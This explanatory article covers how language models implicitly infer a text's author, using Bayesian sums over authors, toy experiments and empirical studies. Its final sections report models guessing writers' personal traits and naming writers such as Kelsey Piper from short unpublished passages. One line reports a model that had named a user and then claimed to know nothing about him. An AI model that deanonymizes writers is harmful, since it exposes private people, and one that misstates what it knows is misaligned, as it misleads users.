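# Conditioning language models on who is writing: hidden authors in text-prediction training

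## Text prediction and the missing author

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train large models mostly on web pages, which many people wrote for very different purposes, and the training text seldom comes with a record of who wrote it. Conditioning on the author means giving the model a label that names the writer or the source (the site, forum or newspaper that published the text), so that it predicts words from the label as well as the words so far. Users can later set the label to request a particular kind of text. How much the label helps depends on how well the model predicts without it.

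### Predicting the next token

Language models predict text in tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., *The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$, which gives a probability for every token that could stand at position $i$, given the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens are the context. Next-token prediction trains the model by adjusting its parameters so that, at each position in a text, the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The text doesn't need to be annotated because it already contains the correct next tokens.

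The penalty for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, a token with probability 1/4 costs 2, and a token with probability 1/1000 costs about 10. Cross-entropy loss is the average penalty over all $n$ tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

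Suppose that in a set of restaurant reviews, the next word after "The soup was" is "cold" half the time, "hot" a quarter of the time and "salty" a quarter of the time. A model that predicts these probabilities has a loss of 1 bit when the word is "cold" and 2 bits otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that puts 90% on "cold" and 5% on each of the others has a loss of only 0.15 bits when the word is "cold" but 4.3 bits otherwise, for an average of about 2.2. No other set of probabilities has an average loss below 1.5 bits. The loss therefore favours a model that matches the frequencies in its training text, whether or not the most likely word is true of a particular soup. The 1.5-bit minimum applies only when the model's sole input is "The soup was"; a model that also had the reviewer's name might do better.

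Papers often report perplexity in place of the loss. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits. It is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained an ordinary model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text and measured a perplexity of 13.2, or about 3.7 bits per token. The figure depends heavily on the kind of text. The *FineWeb Datasheet*, a supplement to the corpus paper, lists a FineWeb model's perplexity as 7.7 on program code, 12.0 on Wikipedia and 23.8 on Reddit. A model with lower perplexity is not always more capable. Two models that Gao and colleagues trained, with perplexities of 12.9 and 13.3, had the same average score over ten test tasks.

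### Base models and post-training

A base model is a model that has been trained only to predict the next token on a large corpus. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with four more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically train the model first on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check.

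Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document the whole training sequence in *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of models whose data and code are public. Their base models went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of more selective material, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the larger model, and post-training took about 9. The selective material already includes instructions with answers and worked reasoning, so a recent base model has trained on some assistant-like text before post-training begins.

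### How a web page loses its author

Web pages make up 76.1% of the tokens in the main pretraining mix of Ettinger and colleagues. They come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied the public web since 2007 and supplies many open corpora. According to *FineWeb*, a Hugging Face blog post on how the company built its corpus, the April 2024 crawl holds 2.7 billion pages. Common Crawl publishes raw HTML, metadata and plain text in separate sets of files. *RedPajama-V2*, a corpus described in *RedPajama* (2024), started from the plain-text files of 84 monthly crawls.

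Other builders go back to the raw HTML. Penedo and colleagues found that the ready-made plain text kept too many menus and too much boilerplate, and that models did better when trained on text the team extracted itself. An extraction program looks for the main body of the page and discards the rest. A recent pipeline, *CuraWeb* (2026), likewise strips out headers, footers and advertisements. Many sites put their name, the date and a line about the writer in those headers and footers.

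Later cleaning can remove more. The filter for C4, an older web corpus, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. When Penedo and colleagues tried this rule on their own data, it removed around 30% of the tokens. It would also remove a line such as "By Jane Smith, 4 March 2019", which has no full stop. Ettinger and colleagues delete repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy of each. Repeated copies of the short biography under a columnist's articles would be candidates for deletion if it is long enough.

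Filtering and deduplication together cut the web collection behind Olmo 3 from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion. When several sites carry nearly the same text, Ettinger and colleagues keep the copy with the latest crawl date, while Penedo and colleagues keep one at random. So even a corpus that records web addresses may record the address of a site that copied the text rather than the site that first published it.

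The *FineWeb Datasheet* prints one complete record, which shows what is left of a web page in the dataset. The text field holds 69 tokens about "a peanut flavoured cream thickened with egg yolks" on a layer of jam, with crushed peanuts on top at the suggestion of Tony, "one of the Wedgwood chefs". A second field holds the page's address on a British recipe site. Only the address names the dish, a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée. The date field gives 15 October 2021, the day of the crawl, and no field gives the author or the day of writing. The person who wrote "I thought was a great idea" is anonymous, and Tony is named only because that person mentioned him.

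Standard pretraining uses the text and leaves the other fields aside. The arrangement is common. AI2 (2023), the Allen Institute for AI, describes the documents in its Dolma corpus as spans of plain text, with the page address as an identifier for those that come from Common Crawl. The address is therefore available in many corpora to anyone who wants to use it as a label, as Gao and colleagues point out. Publication dates fare worse. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, extracted them for a corpus of their own and report that existing pipelines do not retain them. Their comparison marks the extraction of such metadata as absent from four earlier pipelines, FineWeb and C4 among them. (FineWeb's address and date fields don't contradict this, since they describe the crawl.)

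Corpus builders use what they know about a page when choosing training text. Ettinger and colleagues block spam and adult sites by web address, then automatically sort the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. They use these labels to decide which pages to include and how often to repeat each one. The model is trained on the resulting text without the topic or quality labels.

Some information about authorship survives. A letter may end with a name, and a forum post may quote another user by handle. Scientific papers are the main exception. They make up most of the academic documents that supply 13.6% of the Olmo 3 mix, and the filter for personal information in those documents keeps authors' names and employers in research articles, on the grounds that the authors meant them for publication. It is hard to say how far this applies to commercial models. Penedo and colleagues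 note that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and that even many models with public parameters have unpublished training data, so outsiders mostly cannot check whether those developers keep more information about authors.

### Hidden variables, priors and posteriors

A hidden variable is a fact that affects the data but does not appear in it, such as the author of an unsigned note. For example, Ana, Ben and Carla share a flat, and one of them has left an unsigned note on the fridge that reads "Out of milk, cheers". Of the last hundred notes, Ana wrote 60, Ben 30 and Carla 10. These shares are the prior, the probability of each author before anyone reads the note.

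Ana writes "cheers" in one note out of twenty, Ben in one out of two, and Carla in one out of five. Among the hundred notes, the word therefore appears in 3 of Ana's, 15 of Ben's and 2 of Carla's, or 20 in total. The posterior, which is the probability of each author after reading the word, is 15% for Ana, 75% for Ben and 10% for Carla. Ana was the most likely author before the word was read, and now she is unlikely but still possible. A flatmate predicting the next line of the note would do best to expect mostly what Ben would write, with some allowance for the other two.

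The writer of a web page is a hidden variable in the same sense. Andreas describes an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Two kinds believe different sets of propositions, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, and the training text is not labeled by kind. To predict the later propositions in an article well, a model has to estimate from the earlier ones which kind of author is likely to be writing. In real corpora, a page may have several authors, and Andreas notes that some text comes from automated processes with no intention behind it, so "the author" is a simplification for whatever unrecorded circumstances shaped the words.

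The mix of documents in a language model's training corpus plays the same role as the hundred notes, and filtering changes that mix. FineWeb-Edu is the subset of FineWeb that an automatic classifier rated as educational. The *FineWeb Datasheet* reports that a model trained on this subset had a perplexity of 10.2 on academic papers, compared with 12.2 for a model trained on all of FineWeb. On Reddit, the model trained on the subset did worse, at 29.9 against 23.8. Some of that gap may reflect a different prior about who is writing, and some surely reflects less training on forum writing, but these figures can't separate the two.

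The difficulty is easiest to see at the start of a page, such as one that opens with "Most people over fifty do not get enough magnesium". A physician, a satirist or a firm that sells magnesium tablets could have written this, so the next sentence might be a caution about kidney disease, a joke or a price. The training text doesn't identify the writer, but the loss still includes the model's uncertainty about who is writing. The model therefore has to spread its probability over a range of continuations that no single one of these writers would produce. Gao and colleagues give the example of web pages about Tim Cook of Apple, which include a meme ("Tim doesn't cook anymore"), a biography, an interview and a financial report. They argue that people adjust their reading to the source, while standard training treats all four as equivalent samples. After a few paragraphs, the text usually makes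 clear what kind of writer produced it, but the model must also predict the words that come before that.

How much can a model infer about the author from the text alone, and how much worse do its predictions get when the text isn't enough? If developers add author labels in training, does the model predict better, and can users steer it by setting the label? How well does it work without one?

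## What a model without author labels computes

A language model that predicts unsigned text as well as possible repeats the flatmate's calculation about the fridge note at every token, with everyone whose writing is in the training corpus as a possible author. The exact form of this calculation shows that the result is not the writing of an average author, although people sometimes describe it that way.

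### The sum over authors

Treat each text as the work of a single author. Write $c$ for the context, $x$ for a possible next token and $a$ for a possible author. The probability that $x$ comes next is the total, over all authors, of the probability that $a$ wrote the text and continues it with $x$:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_a p(x, a \mid c)$$

The product rule of probability splits each term into two factors:

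$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_a p(x \mid c, a)\; p(a \mid c)$$

The factor $p(x \mid c, a)$ is the prediction for a known author. It still depends on the context, because the same person writes differently about soup and about tax. The factor $p(a \mid c)$ is the posterior over authors, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(a \mid c) = \frac{p(a)\; p(c \mid a)}{\sum_b p(b)\; p(c \mid b)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the prior, the share of training texts that $a$ wrote, and $p(c \mid a)$ is the probability that $a$ would have written the words so far. Statisticians call this kind of summing marginalization, and the result $p(x \mid c)$ is the marginal distribution of the next token.

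In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) write out the same sum for a corpus with two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. They point out that whoever supplies the context controls the posterior. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the predictions towards Reddit for the rest of the text.

An example with two authors shows the arithmetic. Author A wrote 20% of the texts and spells "colour" with a "u" 95% of the time. Author B wrote the other 80% and does so 5% of the time. Both keep to these rates at every occurrence of the word, whatever they wrote before, and their texts don't differ in any other way. When the word first comes up, the posterior is still the prior, so the probability of "colour" is

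$$0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23$$

Suppose the text does have "colour". Author A accounts for 0.19 of the 0.23 probability of "colour", so A's posterior rises to 0.19/0.23, or 0.83. The probability that the next occurrence is also "colour" becomes $0.826 \times 0.95 + 0.174 \times 0.05$, or 0.79. After two occurrences of "colour", A's posterior is 0.99, and the probability of a third is 0.94. If the first spelling had been "color" instead, A's posterior would have fallen to 0.01 and the probability of "colour" at the next occurrence to 0.06. These probabilities change only because the context changes, while the model's parameters stay the same.

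### Sampling a whole document

To generate text, a program repeatedly draws a token from the model's distribution and appends it to the context, without ever picking an author. Another procedure would be to draw one author from the prior and let that author write the whole document. Each possible document has the same probability under both procedures.

The proof takes a few lines. The probability of a token given the tokens before it is a ratio:

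$$p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) = \frac{p(x_1, \dots, x_i)}{p(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}$$

Token-by-token sampling multiplies these ratios together. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves only the probability of the complete document:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) = p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_a p(a)\; p(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid a)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of getting the document by drawing an author first. The argument is exact and works for any number of authors, but it requires the program to draw tokens at the model's own probabilities. The equivalence therefore fails under low-temperature decoding, which favours the most likely tokens, and under guidance, which exaggerates the effect of a label.

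The table below covers documents in which the word occurs twice. The last column describes an imaginary writer who has a 23% chance of using "colour" at each occurrence.

| Spellings in the document | Author drawn first | Token by token | Fixed rate of 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour, colour | 0.20 × 0.9025 + 0.80 × 0.0025 = 0.1825 | 0.23 × 0.7935 = 0.1825 | 0.0529 |
| colour, color | 0.20 × 0.0475 + 0.80 × 0.0475 = 0.0475 | 0.23 × 0.2065 = 0.0475 | 0.1771 |
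| color, colour | 0.20 × 0.0475 + 0.80 × 0.0475 = 0.0475 | 0.77 × 0.0617 = 0.0475 | 0.1771 |
| color, color | 0.20 × 0.0025 + 0.80 × 0.9025 = 0.7225 | 0.77 × 0.9383 = 0.7225 | 0.5929 |

The imaginary writer is the "average author", who mixes the two spellings in 35% of documents. The ideal model mixes them in 9.5%, as the two real authors do. The difference grows in longer documents. Over ten occurrences, the ideal model uses one spelling throughout in 60% of documents (12% all "colour", 48% all "color"), while the average author does so in 7%.

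The formula is a weighted average, but its weights change with every informative token. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) warn in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a DeepMind report on networks that learn to adapt, that a naive reading of the formula suggests a "static average predictor". At the first spelling, the prediction of 0.23 matches neither author's habit. Once "colour" or "color" has been drawn, the predictions lean heavily towards the author who favours that spelling.

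In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) interpret the sum as drawing a hidden source from the posterior, then generating the output as that source would. The documents would have the same distribution if a new source were drawn from the updated posterior after each token. Drawing each new source from the prior instead would produce the average author, because it would ignore what the preceding words indicate about the source.

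Each document the ideal model produces therefore reads as if one person had written it, though nothing settled who that person was at the start. Andreas likewise observes that during sampling, information about the speaker enters the context token by token, and partly by chance. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares this to the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game chooses an object at the start and keeps it, whereas a chat assistant fixes no object in advance and only has to name one that fits the answers it has already given. If the user asks for the final reply again, the assistant may name a different object that fits equally well.

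A reader of finished documents can't tell whether the author was chosen in advance or emerged along the way. The difference appears when a user generates two continuations from the same opening. After a single "colour", a human writer would continue as the same person both times. The ideal model would continue as A with probability 0.83 and as B with probability 0.17, independently each time, so the two continuations would come from different authors in about 29% of cases.

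### The cost of not knowing the author

Entropy, written $H$, is the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach with a given set of information. For the restaurant reviews it was 1.5 bits. The cost of not knowing the author is the entropy of the next token without the author's identity minus its entropy with it. Information theory calls this difference the conditional mutual information between the next token and the author, given the context:

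$$I(x; a \mid c) = H(x \mid c) - H(x \mid c, a)$$

In the spelling example, the split for a predictor given the author is 95/5 at every occurrence, whichever author it is, and the entropy is 0.29 bits. Without the author, the split at the first occurrence is 23/77 and the entropy is 0.78 bits, which is 0.49 bits higher.

At the second occurrence, the extra loss depends on the first spelling. After "color" it is 0.05 bits, because the writer is almost certainly B. After "colour" it is 0.45 bits, because a posterior of 0.83 leaves considerable doubt about who is writing. The first spelling is "color" in 77% of documents and "colour" in 23%, so the extra loss at the second occurrence averages 0.14 bits. At the third, it averages 0.06 bits.

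Castillo and colleagues prove the general version for a stretch of text and any label that goes with it. A model that ignores the label can't bring its average loss below $H(x \mid c)$, while a model that uses it can reach $H(x \mid c, a)$. Their labels describe features of the upcoming text, and so reveal more than an author's name would, but the algebra is the same. They add that a model gains nothing by predicting the label and then conditioning on its guess, because the guess depends only on the context and so adds no information to it.

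Adding up the extra loss from not knowing the author at every token gives the total information that a document carries about its author. That total can't exceed the uncertainty about the author before the first word. With a 20/80 prior, this uncertainty is 0.72 bits, and the first three spellings account for 0.69 of them. With a million equally likely authors, it would be about 20 bits. That averages at most 0.02 bits per token over a document of 1,000 tokens, which is small compared with the 3.7 bits per token that Gao and colleagues measured on web text. An ideal model without author labels therefore has nearly the same average loss on long documents as one with them.

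The extra loss is less evenly divided between authors. The sum over authors includes a term for the true author $a$, so the document's total probability is at least $p(a)$ times its probability under $a$. The extra loss on the whole document is therefore at most $-\log_2 p(a)$ bits. Ortega and colleagues state the same limit per token, although their printed inequality is missing a minus sign. The limit is 0.3 bits for author B and 2.3 bits for author A. For a writer who accounts for one text in a million, the extra loss could reach 20 bits, most of it near the beginning, while the predictions still favour more common kinds of writer.

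The extra prediction loss from lacking a label usually shrinks as the context grows, because each token that is likelier under one author than another shifts the posterior. Once nearly all the probability is on one author, a label adds almost nothing. Hutter proves in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that the predictions of such a sum converge to those of the true source, provided the true source is among the candidates, and derives how fast. Ortega and colleagues note that the posterior itself need not converge. If two authors have exactly the same habits, no amount of text will distinguish them, but a label that did wouldn't improve the predictions either.

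Evidence within a single text can also lower the probability assigned to the true author. If A writes "colour" and then "color", perhaps in the title of an American book, the two spellings cancel out. The posterior probability of A returns to 0.20, and the loss returns to 0.49 bits.

A one-line text gives the model hardly any context to learn from, so the text ends before the model's predictions can improve much. If every document in the example contained the word only once, the model would lose 0.49 bits on every occurrence, however long it trained. The number of possible sources also matters. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares several predictors on sequences from artificial random processes. One predictor, which selects from a known set of processes, gets worse as the set grows, because short sequences don't contain enough evidence to identify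 the right process.

Knowing the candidates is still a large advantage. If the 128 known processes are equally likely, identifying the right one takes only 7 bits of information. Another predictor in the same study ignores the list and estimates the process from the sequence alone. It comes close to the optimal predictor only when the sequence reaches around 10,000 tokens.

Higuchi and colleagues give a rough idea of how much context can matter. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) on strings from 32 artificial grammars, without labels showing which grammar produced each string. Its average loss was 0.92 at the first token, 0.89 at the sixth and 0.72 at the eleventh, then levelled off at about 0.75. Some of this drop surely comes from the structure of the strings, which makes certain positions easier to predict under any grammar, so the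 figures don't show exactly how much identifying the source helps.

A longer context doesn't help the model predict a trait that first appears late in the text. A firm that sells magnesium tablets may write three paragraphs just as a physician would before it names a price. Those paragraphs don't help the model tell the two apart, so at the price, several hundred tokens into the page, it still has the full extra loss from not knowing the author. The same would happen if "colour" first came up in the last sentence of a long essay, because none of the earlier sentences helps to tell A from B. The total extra loss is no higher than if the trait had appeared at once, but it is concentrated in the passage where the authors differ.

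### Why training pushes a network towards the sum

The loss pushes a network toward the sum over authors, even though next-token training never refers to authors and nobody programs the network to apply Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues write the expected loss as an average over authors and over the texts each would produce. Because the penalty depends only on the text, the authors drop out, leaving the cross-entropy against the marginal distribution, which is the sum over authors. This cross-entropy is lowest when the network predicts the marginal distribution itself. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, make the same point using the excess loss, the amount by which a network does worse than the sum. The average excess loss is never negative, and it is zero only when the network's distribution and the sum are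 identical.

This result is about the best possible predictor. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for a network to match it: some setting of the network's parameters must produce the right predictions, and training must find that setting. According to the paper, it is far from clear in advance that real architectures satisfy either condition.

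*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) shows that the model with the lowest loss on a finite training set is one that matches the frequencies of the sequences in that set. If the documents in a corpus are all distinct, such a model would reproduce them verbatim. The sum over authors is the right target only for a model that has learned something general about how its authors write.

Small networks can come close to computing what a perfect predictor would. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 units on sequences of ten coin tosses, with a different unknown bias for each sequence. The bias corresponds to the author. A perfect predictor needs to keep only the counts of heads and tails so far, so it should treat "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" alike. When they plotted the network's internal states, they found an arrangement that closely resembled the grid of possible counts.

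Genewein and colleagues think the same account is plausible for large language models, and expect these models to come closer to the ideal as they improve. They also say a real model may fall short because its capacity or training data is limited, its optimization is imperfect, or its inputs are unlike anything in training. The theory therefore suggests the direction in which large models will develop, but how close they are to the ideal has to be measured.

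### Andreas's toy encyclopedia

Andreas also ran an experiment based on his encyclopedia with three kinds of author. A-type and B-type authors have different beliefs, and O-type authors believe everything. He generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, with the three types equally common, and trained an LSTM on them without author labels. An LSTM is a network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers called the hidden state.

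Andreas first generated new documents from the trained network. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an O-type author. The sum over authors predicts about a third of each. An average author would instead draw every proposition from the pooled frequencies of the corpus. If the two sets are of equal size and share no propositions, each proposition would be equally likely to come from either set, and only about 1 document in 500 would stay within a single set for all ten propositions, compared with 64% in the experiment.

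Next, Andreas tested whether the hidden state recorded the author's type. He trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, to guess the type from the state at the fifth token. It was right 98% of the time on new articles, which may be about as good as the task allows. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equal and separate, one in 16 O-type articles will draw its first five propositions from a single set by chance and, up to that point, look just like an A-type or B-type article. Even the best possible guesser would then score about 98%.

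A classifier can find information that the network never uses, so Andreas also changed the hidden state directly. He averaged the hidden state over A-type articles and set the network to that average before it generated text. The output was then A-type 89% of the time and O-type the rest. Changing the hidden state therefore changes what the network writes, which amounts to setting an author label that no one supplied in training.

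The experiment shows that a network can learn a hidden author variable from next-token prediction alone, even when the corpus contradicts itself. Training on authors who contradict each other therefore need not produce incoherent text. Andreas concludes that it makes little sense to ask whether such a model as a whole believes a proposition, because only the authors it imitates in particular contexts hold beliefs, and those beliefs conflict.

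The toy is also easier than real text. It has three equally common types, and a few propositions are usually enough to identify the type. The web has millions of authors, most of them rare, and they don't write by listing what they believe. Andreas says that people's beliefs and goals are too complicated to represent as lists of propositions. He also warns that when a model has to learn a complex hidden variable without labels, it often learns the wrong one.

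Real models make mistakes that the ideal sum would almost never make. Andreas opens with a text, generated by a 2022 version of GPT-3, whose narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them when they were a child. Each sentence is plausible by itself, but few authors would write both. How well real models infer a text's author is therefore an empirical question, which researchers have studied by testing what models can predict about a writer from the text alone.

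## How much models work out about the author unaided

Saying that a language model infers who is writing can mean several things. Researchers may be able to read information about the author from the model's internal state, as Andreas did for the type of author in the encyclopedia experiment. The model may use that information when it writes. It may also be able to name the author, or one of the author's traits, when a user asks. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It can adapt to the habits of a writer whose name never appeared in its training text, and an assistant can deduce a name through step-by-step reasoning that plays no part in its ordinary predictions. Inferring something about the author lowers the next-token loss only if the model uses it to predict the text, whether or not the model can name anyone.

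### Author information in the internal state

Early evidence came from an LSTM that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. The network predicted the next byte (roughly one letter) instead of the next token. Its hidden state consisted of 4,096 numbers, called units.

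They then ran the network over film reviews and trained a classifier on its hidden state to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. A threshold on a single unit classified 92.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units, so the network had learned to track sentiment without any labels. The unit also affected what the network wrote. When they held it at a high value, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and when they held it at a low value, it produced complaints, though some of these also contained a favourable sentence.

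Andreas interprets the unit as a record of the attitude the reviewer means to convey. This may slightly overstate what the unit tracks. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment, which rises and falls within a review, while the reviewer's verdict on the product presumably stays the same. Reviews are also an easy case, because the writer's opinion affects so many of the words. The network did less well on Yelp reviews of local businesses, where a classifier using its full hidden state scored 95.2%, just below a simpler one that counted common word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network learned little about hospitality or atmosphere because it was trained only on product reviews.

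A writer's honesty is less obvious from the wording, but *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models still group writers by it. If truthful writers share other features, such as a formal style, a model can learn to recognize the group (a "persona") and use it to predict what a member would write on a new subject.

One study tested Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model, on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The researchers recorded the model's internal state while it read each question, then trained a linear classifier to predict from that state whether the model's answer would be true. The best classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that allows for classes of unequal size) of about 65%. It did no better than chance on the fixed instruction before the question,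 and improved as the model read more of the question. Since the model hadn't yet written an answer, the information the classifier used must have come from the question, perhaps from its style or from a false assumption in it.

The researchers also trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on the other 164. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When they trained it on false answers instead, the share fell to 10%. The facts in the training questions did not help with the test questions, and training on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement. Joshi and colleagues therefore conclude that the training had moved the model towards a truthful or an untruthful persona.

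Part of the gain may come from the model answering "no" more often, which they mention in a footnote is often right on TruthfulQA because many of its questions contain a false assumption. On 83 questions about misconceptions from a different benchmark, human judges rated 54% of answers truthful before training on true answers and 59% after, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on false answers still lowered the figure to 31%. The evidence that the model learned a general kind of untruthful writer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it learned a truthful one.

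A further experiment used artificial equations. Each operator had a true and a false meaning (addition and subtraction, for example), and each agent had its own probability of using the true one. In one corpus, some agents were reliable on every operator and others on none. If an agent had been truthful on three operators, a small transformer trained on this corpus predicted true answers on a fourth operator that the agent had never used. In a second corpus, each agent was reliable on a different set of operators. With this corpus, the model predicted false answers from the most truthful agent on the fourth operator, because the training agent most like it was wrong on that operator.

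Classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from the network's last layer, usually with more than 90% accuracy, whichever kind of agent the equation came from. The network apparently computed both answers and used the agent's type to choose between them. But every equation began with a token that named the agent, so the experiment shows that a model can group authors it has already identified. The evidence for the harder step, identifying authors from text, comes from the TruthfulQA results.

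### Examples in a prompt as evidence about the document

A model can also infer what kind of document it is reading, which may explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish", though nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model treats the examples as evidence about a hidden property of the document, called a concept. Here the concept might be the usual order of a Wikipedia biography, which gives name, then nationality, then occupation.

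Their formula is the sum over authors with a concept $\theta$ in place of the author. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the examples. By Bayes' rule, the weight of any other concept relative to it after $n$ examples is

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\; e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

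The quantity $r_n$ is the average evidence per example in favour of the wrong concept. If it settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. For example, if two concepts start out equally likely and each example is half as probable under the wrong one, then after ten examples the wrong concept has less than a thousandth of the right one's weight.

However, a list of examples is unlike the training text. A biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these jumps may look more natural under the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that a model will still infer the right concept if each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps can obscure. Longer examples help because they carry more information.

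The proof assumes a model that matches its training distribution exactly and a concept from the family found in training. To test the idea on real networks, the researchers built a small artificial corpus with hidden concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on it both learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. The hidden concepts in the corpus were crucial to this. Larger models were also better at learning from the prompt than smaller ones with the same training loss, so training loss alone doesn't determine how well a model infers a hidden variable from an unusual prompt.

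*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same idea to activation steering, which means changing a model's internal state directly, as Radford and colleagues did with the sentiment unit. In this view, examples in the prompt and changes to the internal state both shift the model's posterior over concepts. Both accounts make it plausible that large models adapt to a writer by the same process they use to adapt to a task, though the concept is not a particular person in either.

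### Guessing a writer's traits

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine models outright to guess eight traits of the writers. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 51% and the largest 66%. GPT-4 inferred that one writer lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, a manoeuvre that drivers make there.

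| Trait | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

These figures measure agreement with human readers. Staab and colleagues labelled the profiles themselves by reading the comments. They rated about three quarters of the labels as easy and left out any they were unsure of. The test therefore excluded traits that no human reader could detect, so it can't show whether a model detects more than people do. The researchers also chose comments from forums likely to contain personal details, so the results can't show how often a typical comment reveals anything about its author.

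GPT-3.5 was given about 300 words from each of several hundred OkCupid dating profiles written in 2012, and its guesses about the writers were compared with what they said about themselves. It got gender right 86% of the time, against a baseline of 50% for guessing from the population alone. For education the figures were 79% and 56%, and for ethnicity 82% and 60%. It did worse than the baseline on sexual orientation, with 67% against 93%. An ideal predictor wouldn't do that, because it starts from the prior, but GPT-3.5 gave too much weight to weak clues.

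Linear classifiers can also read such traits from a chat model's internal state. In a small trial with 19 volunteers, their accuracy rose from about 55% to about 80% as the conversations went on. The theory predicts a rise, but the volunteers could see the guesses and may have changed how they wrote. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) turned Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained basic classifiers to detect legally protected characteristics. Even these classifiers found statistically significant signals, though how well they did depended heavily on the forum and the trait.

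### Naming the writer

Web pages often print a commenter's name beside the comment, so a base model can name the author by predicting the next token. By 2024, users with access to the base version of GPT-4 had tried this on new comments from a discussion forum. When one of them pasted in a comment by a prolific essayist and added the words "comment by", the model gave the essayist's name a probability of about 92%. A weaker base model with the same training data cutoff gave the name a probability about 66 times lower. GPT-4o, a chat model, also named the essayist from new comments. When it identified another well-known blogger from a recent Reddit comment, it gave a username that didn't exist, which suggests that it hadn't looked the comment up.

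The ability became widely known in April 2026, when the journalist Kelsey Piper tried Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), Piper reports that the model named her from unpublished drafts, from text she wrote at high school and from genres in which she had never published. One extract from a political column was only 125 words long. Earlier models had usually given wrong answers, even with 1,000 words. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), she had a friend repeat the test on another computer in case the model could see her account details, and the result was the same.

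Other writers soon tested whether Claude could identify them from their prose. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) recounts that the columnist Megan McArdle found Claude needed 1,132 words from the opening chapter of an unpublished novel to identify her, and fewer from a eulogy for her mother. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities, but Opus 4.7 named him too. He had removed his name and custom instructions from the account, and when he asked the model what it knew about him in a separate chat with the same settings, it claimed to know nothing.

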